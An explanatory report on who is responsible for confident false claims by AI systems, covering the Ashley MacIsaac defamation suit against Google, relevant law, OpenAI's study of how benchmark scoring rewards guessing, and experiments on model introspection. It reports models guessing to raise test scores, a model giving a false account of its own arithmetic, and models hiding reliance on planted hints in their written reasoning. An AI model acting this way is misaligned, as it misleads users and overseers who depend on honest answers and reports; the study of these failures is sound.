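# Who is responsible for confident false claims made by AI systems

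## What a confident false claim is, and who can be made to answer for it

Chatbots and the summaries that search engines place above their results run on large language models, and they sometimes present false statements as fact. Such a statement is a confident false claim when its wording doesn't express as much doubt as the system's real reliability warrants. The organisation that trained the model, the organisation that offered it to the public and the person who relied on the answer may each have had a chance to prevent the resulting harm. Few countries have a rule written specifically to decide which of them is responsible. Courts and regulators mostly apply older law on contracts, negligence, defamation, defective products and personal data.

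### One false answer, from training to harm

In December 2025 the Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was arranging to play at the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia. Its leaders cancelled the concert after reading a false claim online that he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring. The claim came from an "AI Overview", a machine-written summary at the top of Google's search results, which had blended his biography with that of another man with the same surname, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025).

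A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write an answer, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process does not look up facts. NIST, the US standards institute, calls false output a natural result of this design in its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, because the same prediction can produce both accurate and inaccurate text. The parameters also do not record which document contributed to which statement, so a model relying on training alone often cannot give the true origin of a claim.

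The developer then tunes the model, training it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers until it follows instructions helpfully. Tuning affects the tone of the model's answers and how readily it admits ignorance, and the way developers score models can reward a guess over such an admission. Many services then add retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents and gives their text to the model, which uses it to compose an answer.

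MacIsaac's trouble seems to have arisen at this last stage. He later learned that the content came from online articles about the other man, so the system either fetched the wrong articles or attached them to the wrong person. Google displayed the result at the top of the page, and the community's leaders believed it. The First Nation apologised and blamed the cancellation on "mistaken identity caused by an AI error". MacIsaac told reporters that he had been afraid to go on stage, and that he could not know how many other promoters had passed him over without telling him.

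In February 2026 he sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million, alleging defamation and defective design, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM. He had said in December 2025 that Google had apologised (Lethbridge Herald, 2025), but in his statement of claim he denies that it offered any apology.

### Being wrong, sounding too sure, inventing a source

People use "hallucination" loosely for three failings that can occur separately, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

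Every source of information is sometimes wrong, but a system that lacks an answer can abstain by replying that it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, measures accuracy and hallucination separately. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, instead of answering partially or abstaining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. A low hallucination rate does not indicate wide knowledge. For example, LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is close behind the leaders at 8 per cent.

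The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Fable 5.2 scores 67, which implies roughly 12 wrong answers and about 9 partial answers or abstentions in every 100 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, set an accuracy record of 67.2 per cent on the earlier version of the test, but attempted 72.6 per cent of the questions it did not get right. The most knowledgeable model is not necessarily the least likely to mislead a reader at the edge of its knowledge.

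A system that sounds surer than the evidence allows is poorly calibrated. Calibration is the match between how sure a system sounds, or says it is, and how often it is right. Of a hundred answers marked "90 per cent sure", about ninety should be correct. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 openly available models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, they compared these ratings with the probabilities the models had internally assigned to the same answers. The average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Tuning models to follow instructions made their stated confidence less reliable. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 28.7 percentage points for tuned models and 19.1 for untuned ones.

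Emphatic wording is little better than a stated confidence number as a guide to whether an answer is right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compared answers containing emphatic phrases with answers containing hedges. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used emphatic phrases, and two Llama models showed no significant difference. Those models are now old, and none of this research covers the strongest commercial systems of late 2026. The research still bears on responsibility because users lack access to a better signal. In multiple-choice tests, the models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated measure of doubt, but users cannot see them, as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out. Zhang's team cautions that even these probabilities are often miscalibrated.

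An answer can also give false assurance by omitting a caveat. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact repeatedly asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions over ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots gave outdated information as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Readers would notice the missing caveat only if they already knew the answer.

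*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes contradiction of a known fact, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, from fabrication, such as describing a Sarah Collins who travelled to Mars in 2022. An invented citation is an especially harmful fabrication because careful readers treat citations as grounds for trust, which is why NIST warns of made-up references and made-up chains of reasoning.

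Hallucination, in the stricter sense, is output that reads like a supported statement but is invented or unsupported by the system's sources. It can be true by luck. Conversely, a system that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake makes a confident false claim without hallucinating. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, argues that an assured tone does not define hallucination either. A model may hedge a supported claim and assert an unsupported one, so readers cannot reliably judge from its tone whether a claim is supported. NIST prefers "confabulation", which it defines as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and notes the objection that "hallucination" attributes a human trait to software.

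### Who controls what

Four roles recur in the disputes. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. EU law calls it a provider, a term that also covers those who market a finished system. The deployer uses the model in a service or in its own work, and some economists call it the operator. The user prompts the system and reads or passes on its answer. The subject is the person or company that the false claim is about. In MacIsaac's case, Google was both developer and deployer (his pleading called it the "creator and operator"), the community's leaders were the users, and MacIsaac was the subject, who took no part in the search that harmed him.

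Control over the answer is spread across these roles, and so are the records that could later show what went wrong. The last column below draws largely on Chaturvedi and colleagues, who match each contributor to the documents others can use to hold it to account.

| Point of control | Who usually holds it | What can go wrong | Records to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | False, outdated or very sparse text on a topic | Model card (the developer's description of the model), evaluation reports |
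| Tuning | Developer, or a firm that adapts the model | Assured tone, too few abstentions | Fine-tuning records |
| Retrieval of documents | Deployer | Articles about the wrong person | Logs of the documents fetched |
| Interface and warnings | Deployer | A prominent answer with a faint caveat | Design rationale, earlier versions of the page |
| Prompt | User, along with the deployer's standing instructions | A question with a false premise | Conversation logs |
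| Checking | User, or a professional who signs off the work | Nobody opens the source | Review records |

The people who control an AI system are not always the ones who know when it has made a false claim. A developer can measure how often its model errs over thousands of questions, but has no particular reason to check what it says about MacIsaac, a fiddler in Nova Scotia. A user can check that one claim in minutes but doesn't know the model's error rate. The person the claim is about would spot the mistake at once, but may hear of it only after it has done damage. Proof is also difficult because developers change models after release and deployers change what the system retrieves, so the system an investigator examines may no longer be the one that produced the answer. Google's results for MacIsaac's name, for example, changed within days.

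### The routes to responsibility

A paying customer's most direct route is to sue for breach of contract, which is possible if the company promised accurate information or its chatbot's answer became part of a bargain. Terms of use usually limit such promises, often by stating that output may be inaccurate and that the user must verify it. Whoever the false claim is about ordinarily has no contract with anyone involved.

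Negligence is liability for failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. The claimant must also show a duty of care, and harm that the carelessness caused. The American judge Learned Hand gave the standard of care an arithmetical form in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Let *B* be the cost (the "burden") of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Failing to take the precaution is negligent when

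*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose that checking the identity of anyone a search summary links to a crime would cost $100,000 a year (*B*), and that a false accusation would cause a loss of $1.5 million, the sum MacIsaac claimed. If the chance of one such accusation in a year (*P*) is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $150,000 and the company ought to run the check. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is $75,000 and the company need not run it under this test. (The cost and probabilities are invented.) The formula is harder to apply in court, because the evidence about *P* is mostly in the company's own logs and *B* also includes the loss of true and useful answers that a more cautious system would withhold. Many courts are also reluctant to let claimants recover purely financial loss through ordinary negligence.

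The law of negligent misstatement fills part of that gap. It lets people sue if they reasonably relied on careless information from a party that had taken responsibility for its accuracy. English law has recognised this claim since Hedley Byrne v. Heller (1963), in which a bank gave a misleading credit reference but escaped liability because it had supplied the reference "without responsibility". A chatbot's provider could try the same defence by pointing to a warning beneath the chatbot's answer. Negligent misstatement also offers little to the person a false statement is about, because it protects those who believed the statement.

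The subject of a false claim can sue for defamation, which covers false statements that are communicated to someone else and damage a reputation. How much fault the claimant must prove varies widely. In the United States, a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In the Canadian common-law provinces, the law presumes a defamatory statement false, and the defendant must prove its truth or establish another defence. A rule that depends on the publisher's state of mind is hard to apply when no employee read the statement before it appeared.

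Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if it was not at fault. Legal systems differ on whether software, or the information it produces, counts as a product. Strict liability also tends to cover physical injury and property damage, but not losses from a cancelled concert. MacIsaac pleaded defective design, but this still raised the question of fault, because common-law Canada treats such claims as negligence.

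A regulatory duty comes from statute or a professional code. A data protection authority may fine a company or order it to correct personal data, and a court may sanction a lawyer for filing false material. The authority can often act without proof of financial loss. Fines usually go to the state, so the person harmed may need to bring a separate claim for compensation.

None of these routes makes the AI system itself liable. It is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no property or insurance to pay with. Legislatures could in principle grant such systems a limited legal personhood, much as they created the company, and require a fund to pay claims, but people or firms would still have to put the money in. A system's self-report, meaning its output about its own training, design, records or reasons, is also weak evidence unless something independent confirms it.

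### Four questions to put to every case

Legal labels differ between countries, so the cases are easier to compare by asking who could have prevented the error, who knew or should have known of it, who profited, and who can explain what happened.

If responsibility falls on whoever could have prevented the false claim, then in MacIsaac's case it falls first on Google, which controlled both the retrieval and the display, and then on the community's leaders, who could easily have looked for a second source or telephoned him. A check by Google would also have protected everyone with a common surname, including people whose prospective employers never call them.

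A company's knowledge that its system makes false claims can be general or specific. MacIsaac pleaded general knowledge, alleging that Google "knew, or ought to have known" that its summaries could be untrue. Notice is a warning to a company that its system is making a particular false claim, and it weakens any later plea of ignorance. The Globe and Mail reported that in the week after MacIsaac went public, a search combining his name with a town linked to the other man still returned a summary that included a conviction for sexual assault. That summary later disappeared.

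Profit alone does not create liability under most of these rules, but it is an argument for placing the loss on the business that earns from the service and can spread the cost across its customers, as strict liability does. Google runs the summaries as part of a commercial search engine, while the First Nation lost a concert over the false summary and gained nothing from it.

Explanation matters because the other answers depend on it. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat accountability as a relation in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question them, pass judgment and impose consequences. In December, Google gave only a general public explanation, saying that its features sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context" and that it uses such examples to improve them. A trial might have required a fuller explanation, but MacIsaac's suit ended with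 a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), without a judgment on whether Google was liable.

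## Why models guess: OpenAI's 2025 study of training and test scoring

MacIsaac's suit ended before anyone had to explain in court why software would state a falsehood as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a detailed explanation for language models in general. They argue that pre-training makes some false output statistically likely, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

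The 2025 paper opens with a question about the birthday of its lead author, Adam Kalai. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, the question three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

### From writing text to judging it

A base model is a language model after pre-training and before tuning. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on its error rate that holds even if the training text contains no falsehoods. Their proof uses the model to classify texts as valid or invalid, and shows that a model that does this poorly must also make errors when it generates text.

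The study divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. It then defines a quiz in which half the items are valid texts, sampled in proportion to their frequency in real language, and half are errors picked at random. The model can take this quiz without further training because it already assigns a probability to every text. Its answer counts as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and as "error" otherwise.

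If the model wrongly accepts a false text, it must write that text with a probability above 1/|*E*|. That text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the quiz, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output as to its quiz error rate.

Wrongly rejecting valid texts also has a cost. A well-fitted model spreads about as much probability over the texts it rejects as real language does. The valid ones among them can take up only a little of it, since each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, and the remainder falls on falsehoods. Together these steps give

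error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their real share of the language. It measures calibration only in the sense of how often the model produces certain texts, not how sure its wording sounds. Pre-training pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

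For example, suppose a birthday never appeared in the training text and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore rejects them all, including the true one, so it gets the valid half of the quiz wrong, and *δ* is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. A date picked at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

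Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to judge it well and rarely misspells. Some other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models process text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and counted one D.

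### Facts that appear only once

A developer can estimate how many facts are missing from its training data, even though it can't list them all. Alan Turing devised the method, which uses the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to an unseen species is about 20 per cent.

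Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) used this idea to set a floor under a base model's errors, and the later study extended the result to cover questions and abstentions. For arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern, the floor is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Take birthdays, with *s* at 20 per cent, a billion examples and *δ* at zero. The two middle terms each remove about half a percentage point, leaving a floor of about 19 per cent. With only a million examples it drops to about 8 per cent, so the formula is most informative for very large training sets.

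The number of facts a model saw only once in training indicates how many similar facts it never saw. A base model has no information about those unseen facts, though it may still get the ones it saw once right. Models rarely err on country capitals, which recur throughout the training text, but a private person's date of birth may appear only in an obituary.

References have been a prominent source of hallucination, even though few titles should appear only once in the training data, since authors list their publications on web pages and CVs and other people cite them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, the floor on errors does not excuse a made-up citation, which a lookup could catch.

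### Why guesses survive tuning

Tuning should remove many of these errors, but it removes only some. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist because of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only help a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the study, gives the example of an unknown birthday, where a guess has one chance in 365 of earning the point and "I don't know" has none. Over 36,500 such questions, a model that guesses would on average make 36,400 false statements and still outscore a model that abstains by 100 points to zero.

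The study examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale whose wording suggests that an abstention might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so guessing tends to persist when it raises them.

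That last step is an inference, because the authors did not compare hallucination rates between models developed under the usual scoring and under a different one. OpenAI also accepts in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The account suits a developer, since it puts much of the blame on tests that the whole field uses. But it also gives developers a reason to change their own scoring, and the arithmetic behind the incentive to guess is hard to dispute.

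### Making a wrong answer cost something

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, *t*, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still scores 1 and an abstention 0. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which the 2026 version corrects.) An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80 per cent the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, and it should answer. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. At a threshold of zero it disappears, which brings back the usual scoring.

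Examiners have long penalised wrong answers, for instance in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated in the question itself, and that the field's main benchmarks should adopt this scoring, because a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh hundreds that reward guessing. With the penalty stated, the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large.

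### A model that guesses and a model that abstains

OpenAI's summary compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

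For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and then added an instruction never to abstain. The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2, but it also raised its wrong answers from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. The model itself had not changed, so how often it makes false claims depends heavily on whether someone has told it to answer regardless.

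### How current tests count errors

Published "hallucination rates" do not all measure the same thing. SimpleQA's error rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, while the rate that Artificial Analysis publishes leaves correctly answered questions out of the total. The table calculates both rates from the same results. The last row comes from a different set of questions, so the table doesn't rank the three models.

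| Model and test | Right | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 20.6% | 76.8% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 16.0% | 20.8% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

Fable 5.2 looks reckless in the last column and fairly reliable in the one before it because it answers most questions correctly but guesses more often than not when it lacks the right answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4 per cent uses the narrower count, so its wrong answers cannot exceed about 4 in every 100 questions, a third of Fable 5.2's figure. Leading developers are evidently releasing models that differ considerably in how often they guess. The lack of a common way to count errors is also a practical problem for anyone who wants to make disclosure of error rates mandatory.

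Models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* appeared in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Fable 5.2 now scores 67, even though the testers have removed questions that had become too easy. The questions are deliberately difficult, so the scores are a poor measure of how often a chatbot errs in everyday use.

### Is some error unavoidable?

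Several authors claim to have proved that no language model can be free of hallucination. One proof, which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, uses diagonalisation. In simplified form, the proof numbers all computable models and all questions, then defines the correct answer to question *n* as something other than the answer model *n* gives. Every model is therefore wrong at least once, whatever its design or training data. Chaturvedi and colleagues combine this proof with the minimum error rate for facts seen once in training, and conclude that institutions must govern hallucination instead of waiting for engineers to eliminate it.

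OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it would look up answers in a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), one of the inevitability proofs defines hallucination as any mismatch with the correct answer. By that definition, even "I don't know" can count as a hallucination. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) more carefully counts a failure as a hallucination only when the model still gives an answer.

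The database avoids falsehood by answering very few questions. The 2025 paper cites theoretical work on a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid text. A model also needs a useful signal of doubt in order to abstain, and that signal may be missing if the training text repeats a falsehood often enough. A general chatbot that never errs therefore seems unachievable. But the diagonal proof would hold even if a model failed on only one question in a trillion, so it can't justify any particular error rate. The minimum error rate for facts seen once applies only to well-calibrated base models, and the public mostly uses tuned ones.

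### The price of abstaining

A chatbot that keeps declining to answer is of little use, and some of the answers it withholds would have been right. *I-CALM* (2026) measures this loss by asking the model for a best guess after every abstention, then calculating what share of its right answers it gave at first. A rough version of that calculation for GPT-5-mini gives 16.0 out of 21.8, so the model withheld about a quarter of the right answers it could have given.

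Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. The model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table shows the results on SimpleQA with no stated penalty for wrong answers.

The share of wrong answers is the model's accuracy minus its score at a penalty of 1, rounded. The last column shows how harmful a wrong answer must be, relative to the benefit of a right one, before the safeguard is worth using.

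| Model | Right / wrong without the check | Right / wrong with the check | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.30 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 19 wrong answers in every 100 questions, but also 10 right ones. The check was worthwhile if a wrong answer did at least a little over half as much harm as a right answer did good, and the threshold was even lower for the other three models. This comparison resembles Learned Hand's formula, with the lost right answers as part of the burden. The calculation leaves out the computing needed for two further steps per question. It also treats all errors alike, although a wrong guess at an acronym matters far less than a false claim that someone has a criminal record.

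### Slow adoption, and models that ignore the penalty

Some newer tests do reward restraint. *VB* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about images, gives a quarter of a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's legal benchmark gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. But these tests supplement the accuracy benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues wanted the accuracy benchmarks themselves to change.

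Developers can penalise wrong answers in their own training without waiting for that. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier methods that use a fixed penalty, and reports a way to train one model to follow different thresholds while largely keeping its general abilities.

Stating a penalty may have little effect on its own. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The wording changed the models' behaviour, but the threshold had little effect, even when Moon supplied the probability that an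 answer was right.

The four larger models in the *Nature* study abstained more often as the threshold rose. Without the consistency check, however, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. Moon also applied the threshold in separate software, using a confidence estimate adjusted against known answers. This guarantees the system never answers more questions as the threshold rises, but an adjustment made on one set of questions worked less well on another. A deployer would have to test such a filter on the questions its own customers ask.

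### What a developer can foresee, and what it chooses

Liability for negligence depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and that can depend on how narrowly a court describes the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) says a developer cannot predict which hallucination a new prompt will produce, but also reports the argument that failures of a general kind are foreseeable. Kalai and colleagues' work supports the broader description. A developer can expect false details about thinly documented people and events, especially from a model pushed to answer, without knowing whom the next one will concern. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) also calls fabrication a foreseeable engineering risk, though it says the more immediate legal consequence falls on the lawyer who files the output.

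Developers have little control over gaps in the training data, but they choose how the system responds to them through the scoring used in tuning, the threshold for answering and any check before display. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes treating training constraints and safeguards as evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) ties defective design in defamation cases to whether a better design was available at the time. A claimant could therefore point to a rival model that makes fewer false claims. The developer could answer that the rival also gives fewer correct answers, and the court would need both accuracy and error figures to decide.

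The defence that all models guess has some legal force. Under the English rule in Bolam (1957), professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this rule to AI developers. But in Bolitho (1997) the House of Lords held that such a practice must also withstand logical analysis. American law gives custom less weight. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Learned Hand held tug owners liable for lacking working radios, although few owners supplied them, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt available precautions.

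The excuse has also become weaker on the facts. Since September 2025 developers have had a published account of how their scoring rewards guessing, and current models differ widely in how often they guess. A developer has a stronger defence if its model abstains sensibly and still errs on a question it had good reason to answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answers only when its confidence is at least 90 per cent may be wrong up to one time in ten. Negligence law may leave the loss from such an error with the person harmed, whereas strict liability, where it applies, would make the developer bear it.

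## Whether a model can report on its own training: the experiments

People who would bring a negligence claim can't see most of the training choices that may decide it. They can ask the chatbot how its developer built it, and it will usually give a fluent answer, but this self-report is useful as evidence only if the model had some access to the facts.

### What a deployed model can draw on

A model produces its answer from its weights (its parameters), the standing instructions that the developer and deployer place before the conversation, the conversation itself, and any text its connected tools return. It normally has no access to the training corpus, the records of its training runs, the logs of other people's conversations, or the meetings in which staff decided what to reward, and its weights are not a substitute for those records.

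A model's self-report can still be correct without introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that accurately calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developer trained it to, not because it inspected its own structure. Where the developer has supplied no answer, the model produces a plausible guess based on whatever its training data contained about how companies usually build chatbots.

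| Question to a chatbot | What the answer can rest on | Where to find a reliable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model are you? | Tuning or standing instructions | Configuration records |
| Did your training data include articles about me? | General knowledge of how developers collect data | The training corpus |
| Which web page did that claim come from? | Retrieved text, if it is still in the conversation | The deployer's retrieval logs |
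| Have you told other people this? | Usually nothing | The deployer's usage logs |
| Why did your developer allow this? | Published statements and guesswork | Internal documents and staff |

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that what deployed models write about themselves is largely generic. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) looks for the origin of such first-person talk by comparing Pythia, an open model whose training text predates widespread chatbot transcripts, with the newer OLMo 2. The paper's measure of "self-location" stayed flat as the OLMo 2 base model trained on four trillion tokens of text that might have instilled it. Training on more chatbot transcripts evidently does not give a model a view of itself.

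### An explanation that did not match the calculation

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time, added 36 and 59. They identified patterns of internal activity that corresponded to recognisable ideas, then followed how each pattern influenced the next. One path computed a rough sum, near 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results combined to give 95.

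The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method schools teach. But the trace showed the two parallel paths. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, with its explanations imitating those in its training text. This is a single sum on an old model, but it shows that a correct answer can come with a confident and false account of how the model reached it.

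Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may omit what affected the answer, which limits its use to an investigator looking for causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

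### Comparing a model with an outside observer

Philosophers use "privileged access" for the special way people know their own mental states. For example, you can feel that you are hungry, while others have to infer it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies this idea to an experiment on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, but a different model given the same prompt and sentence did just as well. The text itself contained enough clues, so the result doesn't show introspection.

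The same flaw affects some more technical tests. In one, researchers sorted short statements about moral conduct into two groups according to a model's internal activity, then asked the model to predict the group for new statements. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a simple classifier given only the input could match the model's predictions. When they made the grouping arbitrary, so that a statement's meaning no longer revealed its group, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common group.

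Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a stricter comparison using 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model's internal preference between sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ is

log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂),

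where *P* is the probability it assigns to each. They then asked the model which sentence was better, in eight different wordings, and measured how strongly its answers favoured one over the other.

A model with privileged access should give answers that match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. That comparison is unfair if the other model is very different, so the team included near-twins, which are copies of one model trained from different random starting values. They analysed 294 pairs on which at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25 and was not significantly higher than the correlation with a near-twin's probabilities.

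A second experiment asked models to choose the better of two next words, using four sets of 1,000 items taken from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random word sequences. Again, a model's own answers had no advantage in predicting its probabilities. Most of the models did well on the grammar questions, so they had not misunderstood the task. Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better, and all 21 models tested are now old. Still, a model computes these probabilities afresh for each sentence. If its answers are a poor guide even to those, there is little reason to trust its account of training that ended months earlier.

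### Habits a model can describe

Some experiments find that models have a limited ability to report on themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character of the answer they would give to a hypothetical question. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of it. But they failed on certain questions that called for longer replies, and had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them. The training also did not clearly improve results on a broader test of what models can state about themselves and their circumstances.

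In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which models came closer to describing their own training. They fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, using examples that showed the behaviour without describing it. Some of the models could then describe the behaviour, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

Song and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the original training text may already have linked insecure code with people describing dangerous code, so the fine-tuning could have strengthened both together. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe, is harder to explain this way. The researchers trained models to make choices using randomly generated weightings of different factors, and the models reported those weightings accurately. Because the weightings were random,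 no earlier text could have linked them to their descriptions. But the models may have been reporting something stored during training rather than observing themselves as they made a choice.

Which of these mechanisms is at work matters little to an investigator. If a model's output describes its code as insecure, a programmer can check the code, and the description may reveal a habit that the developer never intended to teach. It does not reveal which examples caused the habit, who chose them or whether anyone noticed the danger. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also found that the ability is easy to induce but is not universal and is tied to particular domains. An accurate description of one habit therefore gives little assurance that a description of another will be accurate.

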